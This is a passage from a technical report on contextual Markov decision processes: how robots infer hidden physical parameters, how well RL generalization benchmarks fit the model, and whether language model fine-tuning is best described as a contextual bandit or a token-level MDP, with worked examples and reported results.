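The table applies this to $1/m$ for two pushes of the block, assuming that the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Forces | Information if friction were known | Information with friction unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 newtons | 800 | 0 |
| 10 and 20 newtons | 500 | 50 |

An agent that maximized the middle column would push as hard as possible every time and never learn the mass, while one that maximized the last column would vary its pushes.

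Yu and colleagues' method first finds the parameters that the data are most informative about, leaving out any that are nearly redundant. It then rewards the agent for gaining information about these parameters, minus whatever the other parameters could explain. In simulations with four robots, this improved next-state predictions by 22% on average over a version without the subtraction, and by 35% over one that rewarded information about all parameters. The total error in the parameter estimates hardly changed, so the method mostly improved the estimates that affect the robot's motion.

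A real robot arm had to work out the mass, inertia and friction of three cubes, pick up the one with the most friction and balance the stack. The method succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 17% for the version without the subtraction, 8% for the version that sought all information, and 42% for a version with a standard physics model instead of a learned one. The paper describes only 18 trials per method, and 42% and 8% don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 18, but the differences are large.

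These experiments also test whether a few parameters are enough. For a humanoid robot with 119 physical parameters, the method selected 16, which accounted for 53% of the prediction error. That is a large share for so few parameters, but the other 103 accounted for nearly half.

### Changes that nobody announces

The Gaussian update reduces the agent's uncertainty with every informative transition, which is right only while the parameters stay the same. Suppose that in the earlier example the true weight is 1, and the agent has seen 100 transitions with $f = 1$. If the weight then changes to −1 without the agent knowing, ten more transitions lower its estimate only to about 0.82, and it takes another 90 to reach 0. An agent that knew about the change could start again and have an estimate close to −1 after ten transitions.

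Murillo-González and Liu's method tries to detect when conditions change. It estimates the probability that the current conditions began at each recent step. When new transitions fit the recent pattern badly, it raises the probability that conditions have just changed. The method gives each set of conditions a symbol, which it feeds into the robot's dynamics model. This suits a vehicle that drives from one type of ground onto another, as long as it stays on each type long enough for the method to recognize it. Murillo-González and Liu report that the method made learning more efficient for a real wheeled robot on rough terrain and for a simulated drone in changing wind.

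A simpler remedy is to use only recent transitions, as RMA does. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also use only recent transitions, but they argue that RMA shouldn't reproduce an encoding of the true parameters. A heavier load and higher friction can both make a robot harder to accelerate, and the robot then needs a similar response to either. A real robot may also change in ways that its designers' list of parameters doesn't cover.

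The encoder learns to help predict the next state from the last 50 steps. It also learns to give similar outputs for pieces of experience with the same physical settings and different outputs for pieces with different settings. This requires knowing which pieces share the same settings, but not the values of the parameters. In one test, an encoder was trained with varying masses and constant joint damping, yet its outputs for new levels of damping still fell in the right order, presumably because damping and mass both resist motion.

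The table compares the method with RMA on four simulated robots. In the "drifting" tests, the physical properties changed by up to 10% every 200 steps. In the "failure" tests, one motor stopped working after 200 steps, and the score includes only the reward earned after that.

| Robot | RMA, constant | RMA, drifting | RMA, failure | Xu, constant | Xu, drifting | Xu, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
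| Hopper | 3,102 | 3,089 | 394 | 3,434 | 3,294 | 596 |
| Walker2d | 4,139 | 4,062 | 292 | 5,320 | 5,293 | 952 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,281 | 9,121 | 2,862 | 8,022 | 7,849 | 2,071 |
| Ant | 1,033 | 623 | 72 | 4,804 | 3,462 | 1,003 |

Mild drift made little difference to either method except on Ant, where RMA was already doing badly. After a motor failure, Xu and colleagues' method did better than RMA on three of the four robots. They suggest that it treats a dead motor as a joint with extreme resistance, to which it can respond at least roughly. On HalfCheetah, which runs with fast, forceful movements, their method did worse than RMA in all three tests, possibly because training the encoder to change its output smoothly also makes the policy react less sharply.

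Inferring the context didn't always give the best result after a motor failed. On Ant, an SAC agent that had trained with randomized physics but didn't try to infer the context scored 1,533, about 50% more than Xu and colleagues' method.

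## Which benchmarks does the model fit, and which does it misdescribe?

A motor that fails 200 steps into an episode breaks the definition of a contextual MDP, because the context is supposed to stay fixed until the episode ends. Many benchmarks fit the definition better than this, but some fit it only on paper. Three questions help to sort them:

1. Does the context stay the same throughout an episode?
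2. Do all contexts share the same states and actions?
3. Can an experimenter tell from two contexts how their tasks are related?

The usual definition covers only the first two, but the third matters for interpreting results. A good policy for a 0.6 m pole probably resembles the policies for 0.5 m and 0.7 m poles, because its length lies between theirs. If the contexts are arbitrary labels, nobody can make such a prediction.

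### Nine benchmarks

The table applies these tests to nine benchmarks, some of which this report has not mentioned before. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* uses the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, a set of control tasks, some with simulated robots. MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) adds rules and goals that combine into millions of tasks, and the agent has to discover both. The Distracting Control Suite changes the appearance of simulated robots, and the NetHack Learning Environment is based on a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) generates two-dimensional physics puzzles.

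| Benchmark | Context | Does the agent see it? | Training and test contexts | Fixed? | Shared states and actions? | Related in a known way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARL | Named properties, such as gravity | Experimenter decides | Experimenter decides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actuator Inversion Benchmark | Usually two named properties | Experimenter decides | 20 for training, 20 new ones in the same range, 20 outside it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
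| Procgen | Level seed | Sees the screen, not the seed | 200 or 500 levels, then all levels | Yes | Yes | No |
| MiniGrid | Level seed | Sees part of the grid | Nearly all seeds, then a few held out | Yes | Yes | No |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Rules and goal | No | Experimenter divides a list of tasks | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Distracting Control Suite | Colours, camera angle and other visual features | Only through the image | Often one appearance, then many | Yes | Yes | Yes |
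| Meta-World | Type of task, positions of objects | Depends on the version | Separate training and test tasks | Yes | Yes | Only the positions |
| NetHack Learning Environment | Game seed | Sees what it has explored | Nearly all seeds, then a few held out | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kinetix | Starting scene | Yes | Random scenes, then 74 designed by hand | Yes | With some effort | Yes |

Some of these answers depend on how one defines the context. If a video plays behind a robot, for example, the context has to be the choice of video, since the current frame changes at every step. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that the context affects only the starting state in several Procgen and MiniGrid tasks. The same is true in Kinetix, but there the starting state includes the mass and friction of every object, so two scenes can behave very differently.

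Kirk and colleagues counted 55 environments suitable for studying generalization. The context changes the states in 42 of them, the observations in 29, the rewards in 20 and the dynamics in 19. They explain that rearranging objects or changing their appearance is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. A method may therefore do well on most of these benchmarks without being tested on unfamiliar dynamics.

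A benchmark can pass all three tests and still tell us little about whether an agent can infer the context, because the state may already reveal it, as in the earlier example of the hidden wind. Smirnov and colleagues found the same in a task where one of four corners, hidden from the agent, pulls a point towards itself. On their measure, knowing the corner would be worth 1.01 if the agent's position and velocity gave no clue about it, but it was worth only 0.11 in the states the agent visited.

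Moving the agent to a random position every 10 steps raised the value only to 0.14, but also setting the agent's velocity to zero raised it to 0.47. An experimenter who wants to hide the context therefore has to check every part of the state that might reveal it.

### What a random seed leaves out

A random seed meets the formal definition of a context, since it stays fixed during an episode and determines the whole level. But seeds have no useful structure, so the level from seed 201 is no more like the level from seed 200 than like the level from seed 9,000.

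Kirk and colleagues argue that this limits what an experiment can test. Suppose an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. An experimenter can then ask three separate questions:

- How well does the agent do with friction 0.7 and gravity 1? This is *interpolation*, because the test context lies within the training range.
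- How well does it do with friction 0.8 and gravity 0.8? It has met both values but never together. Kirk and colleagues call this *combinatorial interpolation*.
- How well does it do with friction 0.2? This is *extrapolation*, because the value lies outside the training range.

An agent might pass the first test and fail the others, which would suggest what to work on next. With seeds, the experimenter can only choose how many to train on: one, a small set, or nearly all. Procgen uses a small set, while MiniGrid and NetHack researchers usually train on nearly all seeds and hold out a few. Kirk and colleagues consider this last option a weak test of generalization because it mainly rules out memorization.

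An average over new seeds can also hide why an agent fails. If an agent solves 70% of new levels, the other 30% may contain wider gaps, more enemies, or an unfamiliar combination of the two. The generator's code contains variables for these features. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates machine-learning research tasks, describes procedural generation in general as a contextual MDP in which a few configuration variables define each level. A benchmark that exposes only the seed gives researchers no direct access to these variables. They can recover them by labelling levels or rewriting the generator, but Kirk and colleagues warn that this takes considerable work.

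Named contexts don't always have an order either. In Meta-World, a goal's position is a set of coordinates, but the task "open the drawer" doesn't lie between two other tasks. Kirk and colleagues expect extrapolation to be hardest for such unordered factors, because the training values don't indicate how to handle a new one.

Seeds also don't help a context-aware policy. *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026) notes that adaptive methods need a meaningful, low-dimensional context, whereas zero-shot generalization doesn't strictly require one. An agent that received Procgen's seed as an input could at best learn which seed goes with which training level, which would be useless on a new level.

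### Why use seeds anyway?

Seeds make it easy to produce many different tasks. Cobbe and colleagues gave Procgen's generators as much freedom as each game's design allowed. A seed can change the layout, the images, and when and where enemies appear. Listing and adjusting these by hand would be laborious. Kirk and colleagues agree that random generation is often the only good way to get a large variety of states.

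Variety alone isn't enough, however, because most random Kinetix scenes are either trivial or impossible. Matthews and colleagues therefore discard scenes that are solved even when the agent does nothing, and train on scenes that the agent solves some of the time. After five billion steps, their agent could solve most of the small handmade scenes without having trained on them. It did less well on medium scenes and improved only slowly on large ones.

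A test context can lie within the training range and still be quite unlike anything the agent has seen. The random generator could in principle produce all 74 handmade scenes, so testing on them might be called interpolation, even though the generator would probably take a very long time to produce a working catapult.

Another reason to use random levels is that researchers tune their methods to the benchmark, often without meaning to. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues give an extreme example in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. In the Mountain Car task, a designer could submit an algorithm with the best policy built in, and it would beat every algorithm that learns. They propose drawing new environments from a distribution for every test, so that nobody can prepare for a particular one.

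Naming the factors that a benchmark varies also makes it easier to tune a method to that benchmark. If designers know that only friction and mass vary, they can build a method that estimates just those two numbers. The method may do very well on the benchmark but fail when another factor changes, such as battery charge. This kind of tuning is harder when a seed changes many things at once.

The protection is limited because Procgen's code is public and a designer can study what its generators vary. To address this problem, Whiteson and colleagues suggest keeping the distribution secret and having a trusted third party run the tests. They think this is practical for competitions but not for comparing results over many years, since the distribution would have to stay secret the whole time.

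Kirk and colleagues recommend combining seeds with named factors. In MiniHack, a toolkit based on NetHack, a researcher can specify parts of a level and generate the rest randomly. For example, a researcher could fix the number of monsters and vary the rooms. This keeps much of the variety while allowing a test with more monsters than the agent met in training.

### Context or chance?

A seed can determine chance events as well as the level. This makes it unclear where the context ends and ordinary randomness begins.

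Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, show that one can move all of the randomness in an MDP or POMDP to the start of the episode. Before the first step, the environment draws a list of random numbers $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and stores it. Each transition then follows a deterministic rule,

$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, p_{t+1}).$$

A policy that can't see the list of random numbers earns the same expected return as in the original MDP. Ng and Jordan remove each number from the list after using it. If we instead keep the whole list and add a step counter to the state, the list never changes, so it qualifies as a context. Every stochastic MDP with a finite horizon is therefore also a contextual MDP whose members have deterministic transitions.

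In a simple game, an agent guesses the result of a fair die before each of six rolls and earns 1 for every correct guess. If the game is modeled as an ordinary MDP, the agent has nothing to learn, because each guess is right with probability 1/6 and every policy therefore has an expected return of 1.

Now suppose the simulator makes all six rolls in advance. The list of rolls is the context, and there are $6^6 = 46{,}656$ possible lists. An agent that could see the list would earn 6, but one that can't still earns 1 on average if every episode uses a fresh list.

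An agent with memory that trains on only 10 lists can memorize them. After two rolls it can usually tell which list it is on, and it then knows the other four results. Its average training return can reach about 4.8, but on new lists it still averages 1. The generalization gap is 3.8, even though the game involves no skill that could transfer to new lists.

A loaded die gives a more useful context. Suppose one face, chosen at random for each episode, comes up half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time. The favoured face is a natural choice of context, with the individual rolls treated as chance. An agent that knows the favoured face earns 3 on average. An agent that doesn't know it can guess whichever face has come up most often, and this rule also works in new episodes.

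This choice isn't mathematically necessary. One could again put the six rolls into the context and describe the same game with deterministic transitions. But training on a few contexts would then reward the agent for memorizing the rolls, which is another reason for Kirk and colleagues' rule that the seed for chance events doesn't count as a context.

Procgen doesn't completely separate context from chance, because all its games are deterministic once the level is set. Cobbe and colleagues explain that the enemies' seemingly random decisions in the game Chaser depend on the level seed. If an agent repeats the same actions in the same level, the enemies repeat theirs. Part of an agent's training score could therefore come from memorizing the enemies' moves rather than learning how to avoid them.

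Reusing the same random numbers can also help. Ng and Jordan test every candidate policy on the same set of random-number lists, so no policy scores higher just because it drew luckier numbers. With two actions, the number of lists they need depends on how complex the set of policies is, as in the earlier bound for training contexts, but not on the number of states.

### Contexts that the agent can change

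The model fits less well when the context changes during an episode. Biedenkapp divides contexts into two kinds. *Allogenic* contexts, such as gravity, the length of a robot's legs or the layout of a building, come from the environment, and the agent can't influence them. They usually stay constant for long periods but may change abruptly. *Autogenic* contexts, such as battery charge, motor wear or a goal the agent has set for itself, result from the agent's own behaviour or internal state. They tend to change gradually throughout the episode.

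Only the allogenic kind resembles the context of Hallak and colleagues, and the boundary between the two kinds isn't always clear. Biedenkapp lists terrain as allogenic, but a robot can choose to walk onto the grass. A self-driving car doesn't make traffic laws, but it can change which ones apply to it by crossing a border. Biedenkapp accepts that the classification depends on one's frame of reference.

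Enlarging the state fixes the model in most of these cases. For example, the battery charge becomes part of the state, and the transition function describes how each action drains it. The result is an ordinary MDP if the agent can read the charge and a POMDP if it can't.

Letting a variable such as battery charge change during an episode makes it harder to separate training from testing. Even if every training episode starts with a full battery, an agent that runs for long enough will reach low charge, so an experimenter can reserve low charge for the test only by ending training episodes early. If the variable is hidden, the agent also can't rely on accumulating evidence about it, as it could with a fixed context, because an observation from 100 steps ago may not indicate the current value.

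Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, study how much changes in context increase a learner's regret. In the simplest case, the next context depends only on the current context, state and action. They add the context to the state and obtain a regret of about $\sqrt{H^3SAXK}$, where $X$ is the number of possible contexts. With 100 contexts, this is ten times the regret with one.

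In harder cases, the next context depends on the whole history. A person who has received many poor recommendations may stop answering questions, even if the latest recommendation was good. Storing the history in the state would solve this formally, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length.

Tennenholtz and colleagues avoid the growth by assuming that a running sum is enough. In their example, a recommender system asks a user to rate items, and the user's engagement $g$ changes according to

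$$g_{t+1} = \alpha g_t + \beta u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is 1 for an item the user likes, −1 for one the user dislikes and 0 for an unfamiliar one. The factor $\alpha$ makes old experiences fade, and $\beta$ measures how sensitive the user is. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, three liked items raise engagement from 0 to 2.71, and a disliked one then lowers it to about 1.44. The more engaged the user is, the more likely an answer becomes.

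The state now has to include only this sum instead of every past question. The regret again grows as $\sqrt{K}$, though with much larger factors for the horizon and the numbers of states and actions. This approach relies on a strong assumption about how people react. A fading sum is the wrong summary if a single terrible recommendation drives a user away permanently.

### Changing the context only during training

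Varying the context within training episodes may help even if the context will be fixed after deployment. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Context Scheduling* on three tasks based on CARL. They varied the length of the pole in CartPole, and shifted a weight attached to a two-legged walker or a racing car in the other two tasks. During training, the context followed a schedule, such as a smooth wave, a random walk or occasional jumps, but it stayed fixed within each test episode.

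The tests included contexts far outside the training range. For example, CartPole agents trained on poles between 0.35 and 0.75 m long were tested on poles from 0.06 to 1.32 m. The table shows average scores at the end of training, excluding the best and worst quarters of the runs. The racing results are for a weight shifted sideways.

| Context during training | Does the agent see it? | CartPole | Walker | Racing car |
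|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in each episode | Yes | 429 | 31 | −86 |
| Fixed in each episode | No | 410 | 92 | 104 |
| Best changing schedule | Yes | 468 | 151 | −35 |
| Best changing schedule | No | 463 | 131 | 592 |

The best schedule for changing the context beat fixed contexts in all six comparisons. But Mráz and Biedenkapp tried about nine kinds of schedule, most with several settings, and picked the best by its score on the test contexts. They had no such choice to make for fixed contexts, so the advantage in the table is somewhat exaggerated. A randomly chosen schedule would be a fairer comparison. Among agents that couldn't see the context, roughly three-quarters of the kinds of schedule beat fixed contexts on CartPole and Walker. On the racing task, all nine did when the weight moved sideways, but only three did when it moved forwards and backwards.

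The large difference in the racing task also depends on when training stops. At their best point, agents that trained on fixed contexts and could not observe them scored 618, compared with 779 for the best schedule of changing contexts. The fixed-context agents then lost most of what they had learned. Changing the context seems to have helped more by preventing this loss than by teaching the agent something new, but there were only five runs of each kind, and their final scores varied widely.

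Mráz and Biedenkapp expected that a changing context would take the agent to more states. They divided CartPole's states into 20,736 cells and counted how many the agents visited. Every method covered between 6.5% and 6.9% of the cells, with no significant differences, and the result was the same for the walker. Training in eight environments at once didn't help either. They propose that changes within an episode keep the policy from specializing too much. This explanation fits the results but still needs a direct test.

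If the pole changes length while the agent balances it, the training process isn't a contextual MDP. It can be described as a larger MDP or a POMDP with the pole length in the state. The test is still a contextual MDP, so the usual definition of test return applies. The change only invalidates the assumption that training episodes look like test episodes, and the methods that rely on it. For example, an encoder that averages evidence over a whole episode would give a misleading estimate of the pole's length when that length keeps changing.

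### Other agents

Whether another agent can count as a context depends on how it behaves. An opponent in rock-paper-scissors who always plays rock is a fixed context. An opponent who copies the agent's previous move reacts to the agent, but by a fixed rule, so the rule can be the context if the state includes the agent's previous move.

An opponent who learns between games is a bigger problem for the model. If the agent plays paper too often in rock-paper-scissors, the opponent will play scissors more in the next game. The agent's behaviour then affects which contexts it meets later, so they are not drawn from a fixed distribution $p(c)$.

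A POMDP can still describe an opponent that learns from one game to the next if one long episode contains all the games and the hidden state includes everything the opponent has learned. But the games are no longer independent, so guarantees for random contexts don't apply. Guarantees for adversarial contexts allow the opponent to choose each context in response to the past, but they compare the agent with the best policies for the contexts that actually occurred. They don't account for what would have happened if the agent had taught its opponent something else.

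Kirk and colleagues leave multi-agent problems out of their survey. They agree that one can treat the other players as part of the dynamics, but most successful methods use the fact that they are players. Treating them as dynamics can miss changes of role during play. In Biedenkapp's example of a football team, a defender who has the ball in front of an empty goal should act as an attacker, and team-mates may need to agree on the switch.

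### Different sets of actions

A POMDP or a larger state doesn't help when the available actions differ, because both models still have a single set of actions. The usual fix is to enlarge that set. For example, all Procgen games use the same 15 actions, and in some games several of them do nothing.

Kinetix takes more effort to fit to the model because its scenes can have different sets of actions. Each motor can be off, run forwards or run backwards, and each thruster can be on or off. A scene with two motors and one thruster has $3^2 \times 2 = 18$ possible commands, while one with four motors and two thrusters has 324. To give both scenes the same actions, a designer can add imaginary motors and thrusters to the smaller one and ignore any commands to them.

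This satisfies the definition, but the same action may have very different effects in different scenes. "Motor 1 forwards" might turn a wheel in one scene and lift an arm in another, so a policy that relied on the motor's number would generalize badly. Matthews and colleagues' network processes the scene as an unordered set of objects and passes information between connected objects, so it can choose a command based on what a motor is attached to.

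### Tasks without episodes

In a contextual Markov decision process, the context is sampled at the start of each episode, but a warehouse robot may run for years without clear episode boundaries. During that time, its loads change, its wheels wear down, and the floor is occasionally resurfaced.

One could fix this by treating the robot's whole lifetime as a single POMDP with all these conditions in the state. This is accurate but loses the separation between training and test contexts. With only one long stream of experience, an experimenter can't average over independent episodes to estimate a test return.

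Another repair is to cut the stream into stretches with constant conditions and treat each one as an episode. Hidden-parameter MDPs do something similar by assuming that the agent knows when it has picked up a new object. But nothing resets the robot between stretches. If it has driven into a corner or damaged a wheel, it begins the next stretch in that condition, so the starting state depends on the agent's earlier behaviour as well as on the context.

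Researchers can avoid some of these problems by controlling the changes in a simulator. *Before We Adapt* does this for continual reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps learning as its tasks change. It separates physical from behavioural context, then varies the physical context and the form of the observations to find out what limits the agent before it adapts. This keeps the useful part of the contextual MDP, a known difference between tasks. Researchers have no such control over a robot in a real warehouse, because its floor, wheels and loads may all change in the same week.

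## Is language model fine-tuning a contextual bandit or a contextual MDP?

Fine-tuning a language model divides into episodes much more neatly than a warehouse robot's work does. An episode starts with a prompt, such as a maths question, and ends when the model finishes its answer. The prompt fits the definition of a context because the trainer draws it from a collection, it stays the same throughout the episode, and it determines which answers earn a reward.

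Fine-tuning adjusts a language model after pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. When fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, the reward may come from a program that checks the model's answer and returns 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward may also come from a second model that has learned from human judgements which responses people prefer.

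Some papers describe fine-tuning as a contextual bandit and others as an MDP. A contextual bandit is a contextual MDP with a horizon of 1, so the disagreement is about whether one step is a whole response or a single token. The choice doesn't affect the gradient when the model gives a single answer and receives a single reward. It matters when the model receives rewards before it finishes the answer, or when someone replies to it.

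### One action or many

*BRiTE* (Zhong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning both as a bandit and as an MDP. In the bandit, the context is the prompt $x$, the action is the whole response $y$, and the reward $r(x,y)$ follows immediately. The policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model responds to $x$ with $y$.

The other description follows the way a language model actually writes, one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Each token $y_t$ is an action, and the state is all the text so far:

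$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, y_t).$$

Transitions are deterministic, since the next state is the old text with one token appended. In the simplest case, the reward is zero until the last token. The prompt affects only the starting state and the reward. Because it remains part of the text, no sequence of tokens leads from one prompt to another, and the states form the same disconnected chains that Hallak and colleagues objected to.

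The bandit has few steps, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, each a separate action. The token-level MDP has only 50,000 actions per step, but its number of states grows exponentially with the length of the response.

### Why the gradient is the same

Policy-gradient methods change the weights of the network so that well-rewarded responses become more likely. In the bandit, the gradient of the expected reward is

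$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. Substituting this sum gives

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x,y)\sum_{t}\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big],$$

which is the policy gradient of the token-level MDP when the only reward comes at the end. For example, if a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole response has probability 0.36. Raising $\log 0.36$ and raising $\log 0.5 + \log 0.8 + \log 0.9$ are the same thing.

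The two gradients differ if the MDP discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first token of a 100-token response receives 0.6% of the final reward. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) compared this discount factor with no discounting in an experiment that rewarded text for its sentiment. The sentiment scores were about the same, but the text was noticeably less natural without discounting.

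Practical algorithms also depart from the formula. The most common one in the experiments below is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The version in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides each response's contribution by its length, so a token in a 1,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. It also limits, separately for each token, how far an update can go. The updates therefore treat the token as a unit, even in papers that describe fine-tuning as a bandit problem.

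### When the difference matters

Suppose a checker rewards every correct line of a proof. The bandit description adds these rewards into a single reward for the whole proof, so a mistake on the last line also gets credit for the correct lines before it. In the token-level MDP, each token gets credit only for rewards that come after it. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) presents this as the main difference between the two descriptions.

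A learned value function, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response, can help even if the only reward comes at the end. Suppose the language model solves a problem half the time, but 90% of the time once it has written down the right equation. In the token-level view, the equation can be credited with the increase of 0.4. In the bandit view, the only prediction is 0.5 for the whole prompt, which doesn't show which part of the response raised the chance of success. However, errors in the value function may make training worse.

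The bandit description fails when a tool returns output or a user replies. A language model that searches the web can't choose its whole response in advance, because what it should write next depends on the search results. A single action would have to specify what to write for every possible result. *Agent-R1* (2025) therefore treats each round of interaction as a step, with feedback from the environment in between.

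The simplest policy gradient still applies when a tool or user writes part of the conversation. The probability of a conversation is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and only the policy's depend on the weights. The gradient is therefore the final reward times a sum over only the tokens that the policy wrote.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

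$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the new policy's responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, the best policy has a simple form:

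$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the starting model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, the best policy answers it correctly 23% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. In both cases, two equally rewarded responses keep the relative probabilities they had before fine-tuning.

The penalty protects the general quality of the text and limits how far the policy can exploit errors in a learned reward. When the reward comes from a reliable checker instead, the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ is often very small. Several of the experiments below use $\beta = 0.001$, and *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) sets it to zero.

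### A baseline for each prompt

Prompts differ in difficulty, so a reward of 1 can be routine for one prompt and a rare success for another. GRPO accounts for this by generating several responses to the same prompt and subtracting their average reward from each response's reward. The result is called the advantage.

Subtracting a number $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the expected gradient, because

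$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b(x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = b(x)\sum_{y} \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

It can greatly reduce the noise, however. The group average is an estimate of $J(\pi; x)$, the policy's expected return in this context, which makes it a baseline for each context. (It includes the response's own reward, which shrinks the expected gradient slightly, by a quarter with four responses, but doesn't change its direction.)

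If four responses have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, their average is 0.5, so the advantages are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, here 0.5, which gives 1, −1, −1 and 1. The update makes the two correct responses more likely and the two wrong ones less likely.

If all four responses are correct, the average reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the prompt affects the update only through the penalty. The advantages are also 0 if all four responses are wrong. When the language model solves a prompt half the time, all four responses receive the same reward in 12.5% of cases. At a success rate of 90%, that rises to 66%. The variance of the reward is $q(1-q)$ for a success rate of $q$, which is the same as the learnability score that some teachers use to choose levels for a game-playing agent.

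As training proceeds, fewer contexts therefore remain useful. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a language model trained on 12,000 maths prompts eventually solved about 75% of them every time, leaving only about 3,000 it could still learn from. To address this, the paper combines easy prompts into harder ones. *RLVE* instead generates new problems and makes them harder whenever the language model solves at least 90% of the hardest current ones. In an *RLVE* experiment that kept the problems easy, the share of useful prompts eventually fell to zero.

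### Testing design choices with the bandit

Two studies from January 2026, by largely the same researchers, treat fine-tuning as a bandit problem and therefore start with a simple method. Standard bandit algorithms learn from the raw reward of one action per round, so the studies examine how much the usual additions contribute.

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, first give the language model 32 prompts per round. The model writes one response to each and learns from the raw reward of 0 or 1. They then add features one at a time. The experiments use three small open models, Qwen, Llama and OLMo, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Each trains on about 7,500 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, or from MATH, which is harder. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly on the first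 attempt.

| Language model and test | Before training | One response, raw reward | One response, advantage | 8 responses, advantage | 64 responses, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0 | 45 | 48 | 56 | 65 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 2 | 46 | 56 | 64 | 63 |
| OLMo, GSM8K | 0 | 60 | 65 | 71 | 73 |
| Qwen, MATH | 22 | 27 | 30 | 34 | 37 |
| Llama, MATH | 9 | 27 | 31 | 33 | 37 |
| OLMo, MATH | 19 | 19 | 19 | 21 | 23 |

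In the "one response, advantage" column, the language model generates eight responses to calculate the average but trains on only one. This raised the test score by 0 to 10 points compared with using the raw reward. Training on 64 responses instead of one added another 4 to 17 points but required generating much more text. Using 128 prompts per round instead of 32, with eight responses each, changed the score by −2 to 5 points.

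The near-zero starting scores on GSM8K are suspicious, because Qwen solved 22% of the harder MATH questions before training and so could presumably do some grade-school arithmetic. Its answers were probably not in the format the checker accepted, in which case much of the initial gain came from learning that format.

Xie and colleagues also tried including stored responses to the same prompt in the average. One new response and seven stored ones worked about as well as eight new ones. This result is hard to reconcile with the table, where training on one new response and using seven other new ones for comparison did worse than training on all eight.

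Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) go further in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs* and train on a single question, with one response per round. With only one context, the contextual bandit becomes an ordinary bandit. Llama learned to answer its training question correctly every time after about 200 rounds, and its test score rose from about 2% to about 40%. Qwen's test score rose by up to 50 points. Writing four responses per round halved the rounds Llama needed, but doubled the total responses and did not improve the test score.

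When the training question was so hard that the starting model answered it correctly less than 5% of the time, the model still learned the answer, but its test score fell below where it had started. Subtracting the average reward prevented this drop in two of five runs with Llama and three of five with Qwen. OLMo learned its training questions as well as the others did, but its test score didn't improve.

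Hu and colleagues also replaced the rewards 1 and 0 with 0 and −1, and training failed. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient. But with one response per round, the first scheme reinforces correct answers and ignores wrong ones, while the second only makes wrong answers less likely, without indicating what should replace them. Subtracting a group average would remove the difference, because rewards of 0, −1, −1 and 0 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1.

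### How many prompts does a language model need?

Game-playing agents often needed thousands of training levels to generalize, but a pre-trained language model can sometimes improve on new questions after training on just one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that specializes in maths. With one training example, its score on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 examples gave the same score.

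That example was a geometry problem. Another, about finding the wind speed that exerts a given pressure on a sail, did almost as well. Wang and colleagues found both by first training on all 1,209 examples and then ranking them by how much the success rate on each one varied. But most of the other examples they tried also raised the score to between 64% and 74%. The exceptions were one with a wrong reference answer and one that was too difficult.

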